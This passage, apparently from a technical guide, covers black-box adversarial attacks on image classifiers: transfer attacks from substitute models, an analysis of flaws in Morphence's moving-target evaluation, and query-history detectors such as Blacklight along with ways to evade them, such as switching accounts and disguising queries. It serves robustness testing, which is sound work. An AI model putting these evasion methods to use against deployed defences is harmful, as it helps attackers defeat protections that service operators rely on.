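Under the maximum-change norm, the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of the sign of ĝ, so the signs have to match those of the true gradient. In the CIFAR-10 illustration from the SPSA sections, every value matters equally, and a change of 8/255 in the right direction brings a margin of 5 to zero. If the substitute has the right sign for only 70% of the values, the wrong 30% cancel part of the effect and leave 40% of it. The margin then falls only to 3, and the attack would need ε = 20/255 to succeed. Unlike SPSA's errors, which partly cancel across steps, a substitute's errors tend to repeat, so extra steps don't remove them.

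Attacks built on smooth substitutes usually transfer better. A complicated model's loss has many small bumps that depend on its training data, and an attack can get stuck on a bump that the target doesn't have. Demontis and colleagues found that models kept simple by strong regularisation made better substitutes on average for telling the digits 8 and 9 apart and for detecting Android malware. On the digits, this held even when the substitutes had a fifth of the training data, and the researchers never queried the target to train them.

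However, their networks had only two hidden layers. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tried 180 combinations of substitute and attack on image services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, and found no general advantage for simple substitutes. Among VGG networks, the 16-layer version did about 8 percentage points better than the 11-layer one, while the 13-layer and 19-layer versions did no better. Starting from pretrained weights, as Copycat does, made substitutes more accurate but slightly reduced untargeted transfer on object recognition.

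A similar architecture also helps, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Papernot and colleagues call its effect limited, but in their comparison at ε = 0.4, a substitute with the target's design reached 76%, while those without convolutional layers reached 43% to 54%. Mao and colleagues found no family of networks that was consistently best against the commercial services. The differences can be large when the attack is weak. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made examples on a ResNet-50 with I-FGSM, essentially PGD without the random start. Of these, 36.5% fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, but only 7.5% fooled a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

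### Why the smallest change is a poor choice

An attack that minimizes the change stops just past the substitute's boundary. Suppose that, along some direction, the substitute's label changes after 5 grey levels and the target's after 7. The attack stops at slightly over 5 and fails on the target, while one that uses the whole bound of 8 succeeds. A smaller change has no advantage here because the tester already allows a change of 8.

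Mao and colleagues saw this on the commercial services. Averaged over their ResNet substitutes, FGSM's misclassification rate was about 7 percentage points higher than PGD's and 12 points higher than the Carlini-Wagner attack's. Their Carlini-Wagner attack was targeted at a particular class, which may explain part of the gap, but DeepFool, which is untargeted and also minimises the change, did just as badly.

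The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for this, the confidence margin κ, which makes the attack continue until the wrong class's logit leads by at least κ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the setting and reports that examples made on an ordinary network reached 100% transfer to a defended one only at κ = 40. A larger κ also means a larger change to the image, so the tester has to check that the change is still within ε.

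A given κ doesn't mean the same thing on every network, because doubling all of a network's logits doubles the gap between them without moving any boundary. Mao and colleagues found that the gap between probabilities predicted transfer much better than the gap between logits. For a test with a fixed ε, an attack that maximises the loss within that bound is simpler.

PGD's adversarial examples transferred to the target less well than FGSM's. PGD takes many steps, which follow details of the substitute's loss that the target doesn't share, while FGSM mostly avoids this by taking only one.

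### What improves transfer

Momentum makes a many-step attack less sensitive to details of the substitute. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) added a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each new one, so an irregularity in the gradient at a single step has less effect on the attack's direction. They also attacked several substitutes at once, which favours changes that work on all of them. They won both the targeted and untargeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017.

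Wang and colleagues' benchmark covers more than a hundred transfer attacks. The next table gives some of its results for ε = 16/255, twice the bound used for CIFAR-10 in earlier sections. The examples come from a ResNet-50, except those in the fourth row, which come from that ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks. Swin is another transformer.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
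|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| Momentum, four substitutes | 99.4% | 32.2% | 65.3% | 43.4% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

I-FGSM fools the substitute twice as often as FGSM but transfers less well to every other model in the table. MEF searches for a region where the loss is also high for neighbouring images, so the example is more likely to still fool the target if the target's loss differs slightly from the substitute's. OPS averages gradients over many random changes and transformations of the image.

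The benchmark's overall averages overstate transfer because they include the success rate on the substitute itself. The best attack also depends on the goal. When the attack had to make the ViT predict a particular class, OPS succeeded on 13.0% of images, while L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, succeeded on 41.5%.

Plain momentum is now a baseline. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds adaptive steps to eight momentum attacks and reports generally higher transfer rates. A tester in 2026 should run at least one recent method alongside PGD, and use more than one substitute if there is enough compute.

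### Measuring transfer

Papers use "transferability" for different quantities. Papernot and colleagues mean the share of all adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* defines it as the target's error rate on only the examples that fooled the substitute. The second figure is higher whenever examples that didn't fool the substitute are less likely to fool the target, so anyone reporting transferability should specify which definition they used.

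Suppose a target model classifies 1,000 of 1,250 test images correctly, an ordinary accuracy of 80%. The tester sets the other 250 aside and attacks the substitute on the 1,000, at the ε of the main test. The attack fools the substitute on 950 images, which is 95%. The tester sends those to the service, and 380 of them, or 40%, fool the target as well. The success rate on the target is therefore

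0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38

or 380 of 1,000 images. Accuracy under attack is 620 out of 1,250, or 49.6%. If the tester had counted the 250 images that were wrong from the start, the attack would seem to succeed on 630 of 1,250, or 50.4%. The 50 examples that failed on the substitute are worth sending too. If 10 of them fool the target, the success rate rises to 39%.

The adversarially trained model in the table above shows why the original errors matter. Most of the weaker attacks in the benchmark score close to 40% against it, which suggests that it misclassifies nearly that many images without any attack. If so, almost all of a reported 40% comes from those original errors rather than from transfer.

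A related mistake is to stop the attack as soon as the substitute misclassifies the image. If the substitute already misclassifies the original, the attack returns it unchanged, and the target will classify it correctly, as it did before. The attack should therefore run for its full number of steps on every image.

The bound ε has to be the same on the substitute, on the target and in any direct attack that the tester compares with transfer. A large bound can also cause errors that have little to do with the substitute. Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, trying up to 1,000 patterns per image until one fooled a substitute. Google's service misclassified 39.1% of the resulting images and Amazon's 16.5%, although the attack used no gradients. A tester can check for this by sending the same originals with random changes of size ε. If 30% of those fool the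 target, a transfer rate of 38% is weak evidence that the substitute is a good copy.

If the service's answers vary, both the original images and the finished adversarial images need repeated queries. Testing a service that returns many labels also requires a rule for what counts as an error. For example, Amazon's service labelled one baseball photograph "Sports" with 91.7% confidence and "Baseball" with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each class and ignored returned labels below a confidence threshold set separately for each service.

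### When transfer fails

A successful transfer proves that the target model has adversarial examples within the bound, but a failed one shows only that these particular images didn't fool it. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes that transfer attacks aren't guaranteed to succeed, however well they do on average. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the ViT misclassified 7.5% of the examples from one attack and 90.6% of those from another, with the same substitute and ε. A tester who had run only the first attack would have concluded that the model was robust on more than nine images in ten.

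Papernot and colleagues attacked networks they had adversarially trained, both by transfer from a substitute and directly, using FGSM with the network's own gradient. For a network trained at ε = 0.3 and attacked at 0.4, transfer succeeded on 10.3% of images and the direct attack on 29.6%, so the transfer test missed most of the weakness. For a network trained at 0.15 and attacked at 0.3, transfer succeeded on 38.5% and the direct attack on only 10.1%, a sign of gradient masking.

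A defender can also block transfer deliberately. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2020), in *Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm*, put an extra network in front of an existing classifier and trained it so that an attack on the combination changes the image in ways that don't fool the classifier alone. The attacker can query only the combination, while the defender also sees the hidden classifier's answer. The classifier's parameters don't change, so its existing adversarial examples remain.

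After a failure, the tester should first look at the success rate on the substitute. If it is low, the attack is too weak or has a wrong setting. If it is high, the tester should run the usual check on the undefended system, with a new extraction. If transfer fails there as well, the problem is the substitute or the choice of attack, and the result is not evidence about the defence. If transfer fails only on the defended system, the defence has made a difference, but it may only have made the substitute a worse copy or changed which perturbation directions work. A direct attack at the same ε, such as SPSA or Square Attack, can then find adversarial examples that the substitute missed.

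## A worked case: Morphence tested with SPSA and Copycat

Morphence is a moving target defence for image classifiers. Its designers tested it with SPSA and Copycat and published enough of their settings for a reader to work out how strong the attacks were. The idea for the defence came from Goodfellow, who argued in 2019 that a model has to keep changing to withstand correlated queries.

### Goodfellow's argument for dynamic models

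In Goodfellow's repeated-mistake attack, the attacker keeps resubmitting one image that the model gets wrong. If the model's ordinary error rate is r, finding that image takes 1/r attempts on average. With m attempts in all, Goodfellow gives the error rate under attack as

r̃ = (m − 1/r) / m

For any r above zero, this approaches 100% as m grows. Keeping it at 5% over 10,000 attempts would require an r of about 0.0001. Goodfellow suspects that many tasks are too ambiguous for any classifier to reach that.

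If a model randomizes its answers but the probabilities behind them stay fixed, an attacker can still look for an image that the model gets wrong more than half the time and keep sending it.

Goodfellow's toy example of a dynamic model is a classifier that stores every input and refuses to answer when one is repeated. The attacker then needs a new mistake for every success, so the error rate falls to r or below. Goodfellow calls this impractical. Two people may ask a spam filter about the same email, and an attacker can avoid an exact match by changing the image slightly. Someone with a copy of the model could also collect thousands of different mistakes offline and submit each once. Goodfellow hoped that later designs would change so unpredictably that such a copy would soon be out of date.

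Goodfellow also doubted that changing the model would be enough by itself. He suggested limiting how many queries each user can make, because otherwise attackers may find mistakes faster than the updates remove them.

### How Morphence works

*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) replaces the single deployed model with a pool of ten, called student models, all made from the same ordinary base model.

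1. Copy the base model and add random noise to its parameters.
2. Shift, rotate or otherwise transform the training images, in a different way for each student, and retrain the copy on them. If its accuracy doesn't recover, start again with less noise.
3. Train some of the students further on adversarial examples. Amich and Eshete did this for five of the ten on MNIST and for eight or nine on CIFAR-10.

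The noise and the transformed images are meant to make the students differ, so that an adversarial example made on one is less likely to fool another. Leaving some students without adversarial training preserves accuracy on ordinary images.

All ten students classify each incoming image, and Morphence returns the answer of the most confident one. Amich and Eshete expected the adversarially trained students to be most confident on adversarial examples and the others to be most confident on ordinary images. After a set number of queries, Q_max, a new pool of students replaces the old one. Amich and Eshete used 5,000 test images, five pools and a Q_max of 1,000.

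That value suits the experiment, but a real service would struggle to achieve it. New pools have to be ready in time, which according to Amich and Eshete requires

Q_max ≥ T_n / (K · T_q)

where T_n is the time it takes to build a pool, T_q the time per query and K the number of pools in reserve. um-dsp, the GitHub account that hosts the Morphence code, warns that generating adversarially trained students can take several hours. Suppose a pool takes three hours, the service answers 100 queries a second and five pools are in reserve. Q_max then has to be at least 216,000, and it rises to about 1.1 million when only one pool is left. At 100 queries a second, a pool with a Q_max of 1,000 lasts ten seconds, so the defender would need to build about a thousand pools in parallel.

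### The published results

The table gives accuracy on the 5,000 test images. For Morphence on CIFAR-10, the first figure is for eight adversarially trained students and the second for nine.

| Model | No attack | SPSA | Copycat, then FGSM | Copycat, then Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 99.72% | 29.04% | 40.33% | 97.04% | 9.98% | 0.0% |
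| MNIST, adversarially trained | 97.17% | 59.43% | 72.75% | 98.63% | 42.38% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, Morphence | 99.04% | 97.77% | 74.06% | 98.82% | 71.43% | 97.75% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 83.63% | 38.96% | 16.95% | 51.36% | 19.98% | 1.25% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 75.37% | 59.08% | 39.26% | 54.72% | 36.62% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, Morphence | 84.64%, 82.65% | 60.85%, 62.83% | 39.75%, 40.81% | 58.12%, 55.03% | 36.44%, 38.78% | 44.50%, 40.91% |

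Morphence did best on MNIST, where it kept almost 98% accuracy under both SPSA and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under SPSA on CIFAR-10, it beat adversarial training by only 2 to 4 points.

Against Copycat with FGSM, Morphence led by 1.3 points on MNIST and by 0.5 or 1.6 on CIFAR-10. With 5,000 images, two equally robust models could differ by nearly two points by chance, so these results are weak evidence that Morphence resists extraction better than a single adversarially trained model.

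### Signs that SPSA was too weak

SPSA left the undefended models with 29% and 39% accuracy, although it could change each input value by up to 0.3. An attack allowed to make changes that large should bring an undefended model's accuracy close to zero. FGSM lowered accuracy considerably further with a single step.

Amich and Eshete list 128 samples, 10 steps and a learning rate of 0.01 for SPSA. The sample count is also the default in torchattacks. If "samples" refers to directions, which take two queries each, SPSA made 2,560 queries per image. If it refers to single queries, SPSA made 1,280. Uesato and colleagues allowed 640 times the larger figure.

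The attack also used too few steps for the size of the bound. If the code uses Adam, as most versions of SPSA do, ten steps of 0.01 change a value by about 0.1, a third of what the test allows. Moving from one edge of the allowed range to the other would take 60 steps.

Even so, the small budget doesn't explain everything. Uesato and colleagues needed only 2,048 evaluations to bring an undefended CIFAR-10 network below 5% accuracy, at a much tighter bound of 8 grey levels. The scale of the images may also be a factor. Amich and Eshete specify a range of 0 to 1 only for MNIST, and many programs rescale CIFAR-10 images so that one unit covers roughly a quarter of the usual range. If theirs did, the whole SPSA run could move a value by only about 6 grey levels.

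The clearest evidence comes from a follow-up paper, *Morphence-2.0*, in which Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) tested the same models with PGD at the same bound of 0.3. The next table compares those accuracies with the ones for SPSA.

| Model | MNIST, SPSA | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, SPSA | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 29.04% | 0.3% | 38.96% | 10.13% |
| Adversarially trained | 59.43% | 4.14% | 59.08% | 14.47% |
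| Morphence | 97.77% | 58.02% | 60.85%, 62.83% | 10.14%, 10.28% |

The researchers made the PGD examples for Morphence on the base model, without querying Morphence. These examples still lowered its accuracy far more than SPSA did, even though SPSA had access to Morphence's scores. At this bound, Morphence's true robust accuracy is at most 58% on MNIST and about 10% on CIFAR-10, where guessing also gives 10%. The robust accuracy measured with SPSA was therefore too high by at least 40 points on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

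### A possible reason for the 97.77%

The SPSA settings were the same for all three models, so they don't explain why Morphence did so much better than the other two on MNIST. Part of the reason may be that Morphence returns the prediction of its most confident student model.

The MNIST network ends in a softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose one student gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.999999. Morphence reports the second student's output. A probe that lowers the gap between the top two logits by 0.1 would reduce the first student's probability by about 0.001 but the second's by only 0.0000001, which is barely more than the spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. For a slightly more confident student, the change would round to zero, and Adam can't recover it even though it can rescale small gradients.

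If the attack code used these probabilities directly, choosing the most confident of ten students would have given SPSA the flattest score available, and gradient masking would have made the model seem robust. The published description of the CIFAR-10 network includes no softmax, which fits the much smaller gain there. A tester could check this explanation by repeating the MNIST attack with the margin computed from logits.

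### Which queries counted towards renewal

Amich and Eshete credit the SPSA results to Morphence's "dynamic characteristic", which they say disrupts the attack's search. Renewal could do this only if the pool changed while SPSA was working on an image. SPSA makes 1,280 or 2,560 queries per image, so the pool would change at least once during every attack if each query counted towards the limit of 1,000.

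The published numbers rule out pool renewal as the reason SPSA failed. Amich and Eshete put the total at 5,000 queries, one for each test image, and each pool classified 1,000 of those images. That total can't include SPSA's probes, which would bring it to at least 6.4 million, enough to use up 6,400 pools, when only five had been built. SPSA therefore attacked a fixed pool for essentially every image.

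Between renewals, Morphence is deterministic. Its ten students produce the same confidences each time they receive a given image, so the same student's answer is always returned. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) calls such a defence "hybrid" because its answers stay the same until some condition, such as a query limit, triggers a change. The paper uses "dynamic" only for defences that may answer the same input differently from one query to the next.

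A slight change to the image may switch a probe from one student to another. At the switching point, the two students are equally confident. If they predict the same class, the score changes smoothly enough for SPSA to follow. If they predict different classes, the score jumps, but always at the same place, so an attacker can find the jump and use it.

### What renewal did achieve

In a separate experiment, Amich and Eshete ran SPSA on the first pool only and sent the resulting images to the other four. On MNIST, about 87% of the examples that had fooled the first pool failed on the later ones. On CIFAR-10, only 21% failed.

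The 87% probably comes from very few images. Amich and Eshete give no counts, but SPSA lowered Morphence's overall MNIST accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 99.04% to 97.77%. If the first pool performed about as well, the attack fooled it on about 13 images in every 1,000, and 11 of those failed later. On CIFAR-10, with nine adversarially trained students, SPSA fooled the pool on about 200 images in every 1,000, and about 160 of those would still have worked after renewal. A weak attack also tends to produce examples that have only just crossed a boundary, so they fail if the boundary moves slightly.

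Goodfellow's repeated-mistake attack is the one that renewal should stop, and his formula estimates how well it would. If we assume, in the defender's favour, that every mistake disappears when the pool changes, m is 1,000. On MNIST, Morphence's ordinary error rate is 0.96%, so an attacker needs about 104 attempts to find a mistake and can repeat it for the remaining 896, and the error rate under attack is 90%. On CIFAR-10, the rate under attack is 99%, because finding a mistake takes only six or seven attempts. To hold the rate to 50% on MNIST, the defender would have to replace the pool about every 208 queries.

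### The "white-box" results

"White-box" normally means the attacker has full access to the system under test. For FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, Amich and Eshete gave the attacker full access to the base model, which Morphence's users never query. The Morphence results therefore measure how well adversarial examples made on the base model transfer to Morphence.

The fixed models apparently had no such advantage. Carlini-Wagner reduced the adversarially trained MNIST model to 0.0% accuracy, which is hard to explain unless the researchers attacked that model directly. When they made the examples on a Copycat substitute, the same model kept 98.63% accuracy. The undefended model kept 97.04%, so Carlini-Wagner examples barely transfer on MNIST even to a model with no defence. Attacks that look for the smallest change usually transfer poorly, which makes Morphence's 97.75% much less surprising.

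Another experiment in the Morphence paper separates the effect of the pool from that of adversarial training. It used pools of four students and varied how many of them had adversarial training. When none did, accuracy on MNIST rose from 0% to about 91% under Carlini-Wagner, but only from 10% to about 18% under FGSM. Noise and retraining moved the decision boundaries enough to defeat the smallest changes to an image, but most of Morphence's protection against larger changes came from adversarial training.

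A test with full access would run PGD on the whole pool. At each step, it would follow either the gradient of the most confident student or the average gradient of all ten.

### How Copycat ran

Amich and Eshete changed Copycat in the attacker's favour. They gave the attacker transformed versions of the target model's own training images instead of unrelated photographs, and they gave the substitute the target's architecture. They wanted a worst case, which is reasonable when testing a defence, but their results don't show how well the attack works when the attacker has to use unrelated photographs or guess the architecture.

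The Morphence paper doesn't report how many queries the extraction used, which pools answered them or how often the substitute agreed with Morphence. One pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would use up 60 pools at 1,000 queries each. There were only five pools, so either the substitute learned from far fewer images or most of its labels came from pools that should already have expired. The repository has commands for training a substitute on Morphence, so a tester who repeats the experiment can record the missing numbers.

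According to a note above those commands, the experiments "do not take part in the paper". The note is probably out of date, because the published table includes the Copycat rows and the three black-box attacks mentioned in Amich and Eshete's conference abstract include the two Copycat attacks.

Amich and Eshete write that examples from Copycat substitutes are much less effective than those made with full access. This is true on MNIST, but on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, FGSM examples from the substitute left 16.95% accuracy, while FGSM on the model itself left 19.98%. An attack on a copy shouldn't beat the same attack on the original. A single step of 0.3 may be so large that its exact direction hardly matters, and sending the same images with random changes of that size would test this.

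### Why renewal affects SPSA and extraction differently

Suppose every query did count towards renewal. An SPSA attack on an image would then have to finish before the target changed too much. If the attacker were the only user, each pool would last for 500 pairs of probes, and at most one pair would be split between two pools at each change. Mismatched answers would therefore hardly affect the gradient estimate. The bigger problem is that the attacker has been moving the image towards the old pool's boundary and must now move it towards the new pool's.

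How much progress an attacker loses when the pool changes depends on how similar the old and new pools are. Amich and Eshete measured how often adversarial examples transfer between students that had no adversarial training. When the students were trained on differently transformed images, 78% of the SPSA examples that fooled one CIFAR-10 student also fooled another, compared with 40% on MNIST. Training them all on the same images raised the figures to 84% and 52%. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who is halfway through attacking an image when the pool changes would probably keep most of the progress.

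Renewal would hinder the attacker more on a busy service if the limit counts all customers' queries together. An attacker who sends 1% of the traffic would see a new pool after every ten or so of their own queries. The two queries in many SPSA pairs would then go to different pools, and SPSA would need more directions to average out the mismatches. That rate of renewal is also the hardest for the defender to sustain.

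Extraction depends much less on when each answer arrives. If a Copycat attacker collects 60,000 labels from 60 pools, each label comes from the pool active at the time. The labels match a fixed model's wherever the pools agree, and where they disagree the substitute tends to learn the most common answer. It ends up imitating the behavior that the pools inherit from the base model, which the next pool will share. An adversarial example that crosses the shared decision boundary by a wide margin therefore has a good chance of working after the next renewal.

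Renewing the pool can therefore make a finished SPSA example useless without making a Copycat substitute out of date. To make the substitute out of date too, the defender would probably have to start from a new base model that makes different mistakes. A tester can compare a substitute trained on labels from one pool with another trained on the same number of labels from many pools by using each to attack a pool that neither has seen.

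Some extractions may finish before Morphence first renews its pool. In malware detection, Rashid and Such achieved high evasion rates against several moving target defences with substitutes trained on 100 samples or fewer, at most a tenth of the number of queries a Morphence pool answers before renewal.

### What supports the designers' claims

Amich and Eshete make a good case for Morphence on ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered the fixed model's accuracy by 8 points, while Morphence's fell by at most one. This result doesn't depend on the strength of any attack, and a company might accept a defence that improves robustness only slightly if customers don't notice it. They also ran SPSA at the same settings on every model, so the ranking is fair for an attacker with few queries.

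The Morphence paper considers Goodfellow's suggestion of refusing to answer suspicious users, but rejects it because it is hard to identify an attacker from queries alone and a mistake would lock out a customer. Renewing the models puts a greater burden on the defender but affects every user equally.

The Morphence paper also acknowledges that on CIFAR-10 the defense "might struggle against highly transferable attacks". The PGD results a year later confirmed this.

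### Morphence 2.0 and the misrouted PGD images

In the follow-up, Amich and colleagues recorded which students answered each kind of image and traced the failure under PGD to the rule for choosing a student. On CIFAR-10, the first version sent 91% of ordinary images to the students without adversarial training, as its designers had hoped. But it also sent those students almost all the PGD images and more than half of the FGSM images.

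PGD keeps raising the loss after an image has crossed the boundary, so it tends to make the fooled model very confident in the wrong class. Adversarially trained networks are usually less confident. A rule that picks the most confident student can therefore choose one fooled student over nine that are right. When nine of the ten students were adversarially trained, the tenth supplied the answer for nearly every PGD image, and Morphence did no better than the undefended model. Carlini-Wagner stops just past the boundary, where the fooled student is barely confident, which helps explain why Morphence did much better against that attack.

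Morphence 2.0 adds an out-of-distribution detector, which measures how unusual an image is compared with the training data. The detector is a separate network, trained without labels, that converts images into feature vectors. It groups the vectors of ordinary images into clusters and calculates how far a new image's vector lies from them. If the distance is above a threshold, Morphence 2.0 returns the prediction of the most confident adversarially trained student. Otherwise, it returns the prediction of the most confident remaining student.

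The researchers set the threshold at the 95th or 90th percentile of the distances for ordinary images. At the 90th percentile, about one ordinary image in ten goes to the adversarially trained students by design. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 with nine such students.

| Version | PGD images sent to adversarially trained students | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
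|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | almost none | 82.65% | 10.28% | 62.83% |
| 2.0, 95th percentile | 44% | 83.34% | 28.19% | 70.06% |
| 2.0, 90th percentile | 100% | 79.44% | 52.04% | 75.13% |

Better routing helped, but at the stricter threshold it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 3 points. On MNIST, the detector sorted ordinary, FGSM and PGD images perfectly, and accuracy under PGD rose from 58.02% to 94.08%.

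These PGD images still came from the base model, and nobody had optimised them to look normal to the detector. In the published design, the detector doesn't change when the pool does, so an attacker has a fixed target. The SPSA figures are as doubtful as before, because the researchers refer to the first paper for the attack's details. They did not repeat the Copycat test, so it is still unknown whether the detector makes Morphence harder to copy.

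Later designs also use a pool of models, but not all of them renew it. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes that operators periodically update a pool of detectors and combine the detectors' decisions. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) adapted Morphence to forecasting and added noise to one part of each student model at a time. Training a pool took between 6 and 91 times the resources needed to train a single model. They kept the same pool throughout, tested it only with gradient attacks and left adaptive attacks for future work.

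## Testing a service that watches its query history

Morphence responds to attackers by changing its models, whereas a query-history detector keeps the model fixed and looks for signs of an attack in the queries. Goodfellow's toy classifier, which refuses repeated inputs, is a crude detector of this kind. Practical detectors also recognise near-copies of earlier inputs.

For each query, the service stores a fingerprint, a compact code that is the same or nearly the same for similar images. It compares each new fingerprint with the stored ones and, if the match is close enough, rejects the query or closes the account. Storage is finite, so the service deletes old fingerprints from time to time.

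### Nearest neighbours within an account

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an early detector of this kind. It uses a neural network to convert each queried image into 256 numbers. The network is trained to give similar numbers to an image and a slightly rotated, cropped or brightened version of it. For each new query, the detector computes the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a customer sent them in random order.

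SPSA's queries are much closer together than that. The arithmetic is simplest for a version of the detector that uses the Euclidean distance between the images themselves. Its threshold is 5.07 for pixel values from 0 to 1. At δ = 0.01, the two probes in a pair differ by 0.02 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so they are 0.02 × √3,072 ≈ 1.1 apart. Probes from different pairs in the same step differ in only about half the values and are about 0.8 apart. Even queries from different steps are at most 4.6 apart at ε = 8/255, because they stay close to the original image. If the service kept the whole history, this simpler detector would flag every query from the 51st onwards.

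Chen and colleagues tested the full detector with the Boundary Attack and with NES, a method similar to SPSA. They let the attacks continue after each alarm and counted the alarms, since the attacker would lose an account each time. The last three rows show attacks adapted to the detector.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success | Queries per success | Alarms | Queries per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
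| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES, best simple disguise | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES, learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Local substitute for each image | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that a detector that compares each query with k neighbours can raise at most one alarm per k + 1 queries, or one per 51 when k is 50. The fall from 6,377 alarms to 97 therefore exaggerates the effect of the learned disguise. Most of the fall came from tuning NES to use far fewer queries, and the alarm rate per query fell by only 63%.

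The classifier in these tests returned only labels, so NES needed many queries. SPSA needs scores, and Chen and colleagues suspect that services that return scores are harder to defend. They estimate that a customer who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would leave 10.8 million codes, which would take up 5.5 GB and cost about $0.14 a month to store.

### Matching fingerprints across accounts

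Attackers can evade an account-based detector by opening more accounts. *Blacklight* ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10 against the detector just described, switching accounts after each ban. The detector flagged only 1% to 2% of the attack queries, and the attacks succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, as often as they did without the detector.

Blacklight itself compares every query with those from all accounts. It computes each fingerprint as follows.

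1. Add a secret random offset to every pixel value, wrapping round at 255, and round the results down to coarse levels 50 apart.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image (50 values for ImageNet) and compute a hash of each position. A hash is a short code that nobody can easily convert back into the input. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 of them.
3. Keep the 50 hashes with the highest values.
4. Reject the query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any earlier fingerprint.

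A tiny change to an image moves few pixel values across a rounding boundary, so most windows keep the same hash. Unrelated photographs share almost no hashes.

*Blacklight* reports that its detector caught all eight attacks on all four datasets. Without the defence, a score-based version of NES succeeded on every image from CIFAR-10, after an average of 12,621 queries. Blacklight first detected this attack after two queries, flagged 98.3% of its queries, and reduced its success rate to 0% within a limit of 100,000 queries. It flagged only 64.4% of the Boundary Attack's queries on the same dataset, but this was enough to stop the attack.

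Each fingerprint takes 1.6 KB, so a million queries take about 2 GB, including the database's overhead. With a million queries stored, the check adds 4 to 8 milliseconds to a CIFAR-10 classification that takes 50 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues' detector would need 12 seconds per query if all customers shared one history.

None of these tests included SPSA. Chen and colleagues give NES's default probe size as 0.001, a tenth of SPSA's usual 0.01, and fingerprints match less well as probes get larger. A tester should therefore run SPSA itself rather than rely on results for NES.

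### Why these detectors miss Copycat

Copycat's queries are distinct photographs that the attacker selects before seeing any answers. To measure false alarms, *Blacklight* sent its detector a million ImageNet photographs, which amount to a Copycat query set. The detector flagged 0.37% of them, so an attacker collecting labels for those photographs would have lost about 3,700 labels and kept the rest.

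Using the substitute doesn't reveal the attack either, because the service receives each finished example only once and has no earlier near-copy to compare it with. Chen et al. and *Blacklight* both acknowledge that their detectors can't stop attacks that use a substitute.

Some variants of extraction are easier to recognise because their queries are similar or identical. Papernot's method sends altered versions of the same seed images, and an attacker who repeats each photograph to average out a service's noise sends exact duplicates. Blacklight also detected hybrid attacks, which start from an example made on a substitute model and then refine it with queries. These attacks needed 1,240 to 1,473 queries on average, but Blacklight flagged them after two queries.

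### Detectors that follow a sequence

Blacklight looks for a single close match, while *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. An attack's queries form a growing tree, with many probes around one image before the attack moves to the next. Honest users' queries mostly remain isolated. The detector adds up the similarities in each tree, flags unusually high totals and passes trees with more than 15 queries to a neural network that evaluates their shape. It keeps only the 20 most suspicious trees in memory and resets everything once a day.

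Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compare the changes between successive queries. If SPSA sends x + δv, x − δv and then x + δw, where v and w are independent random directions, the first change is −2δv and the second is δ(v + w). Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between the two changes is close to −1/√2, or −0.71. Unrelated photographs give widely scattered values. They found a strong peak at −0.71 for NES, and SPSA should produce the same peak if it sends its probes in pairs. Code that sends all the x + δv probes first would give a peak near −0.5.

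Their detector, GWAD, passes a histogram of the last 256 cosines to a small classifier. It detected at least 99.4% of the query sequences from six attacks, and 100% of those from NES. Since GWAD compares consecutive queries, a tester should mix the attack's queries with other customers' queries, as they would be on a real service.

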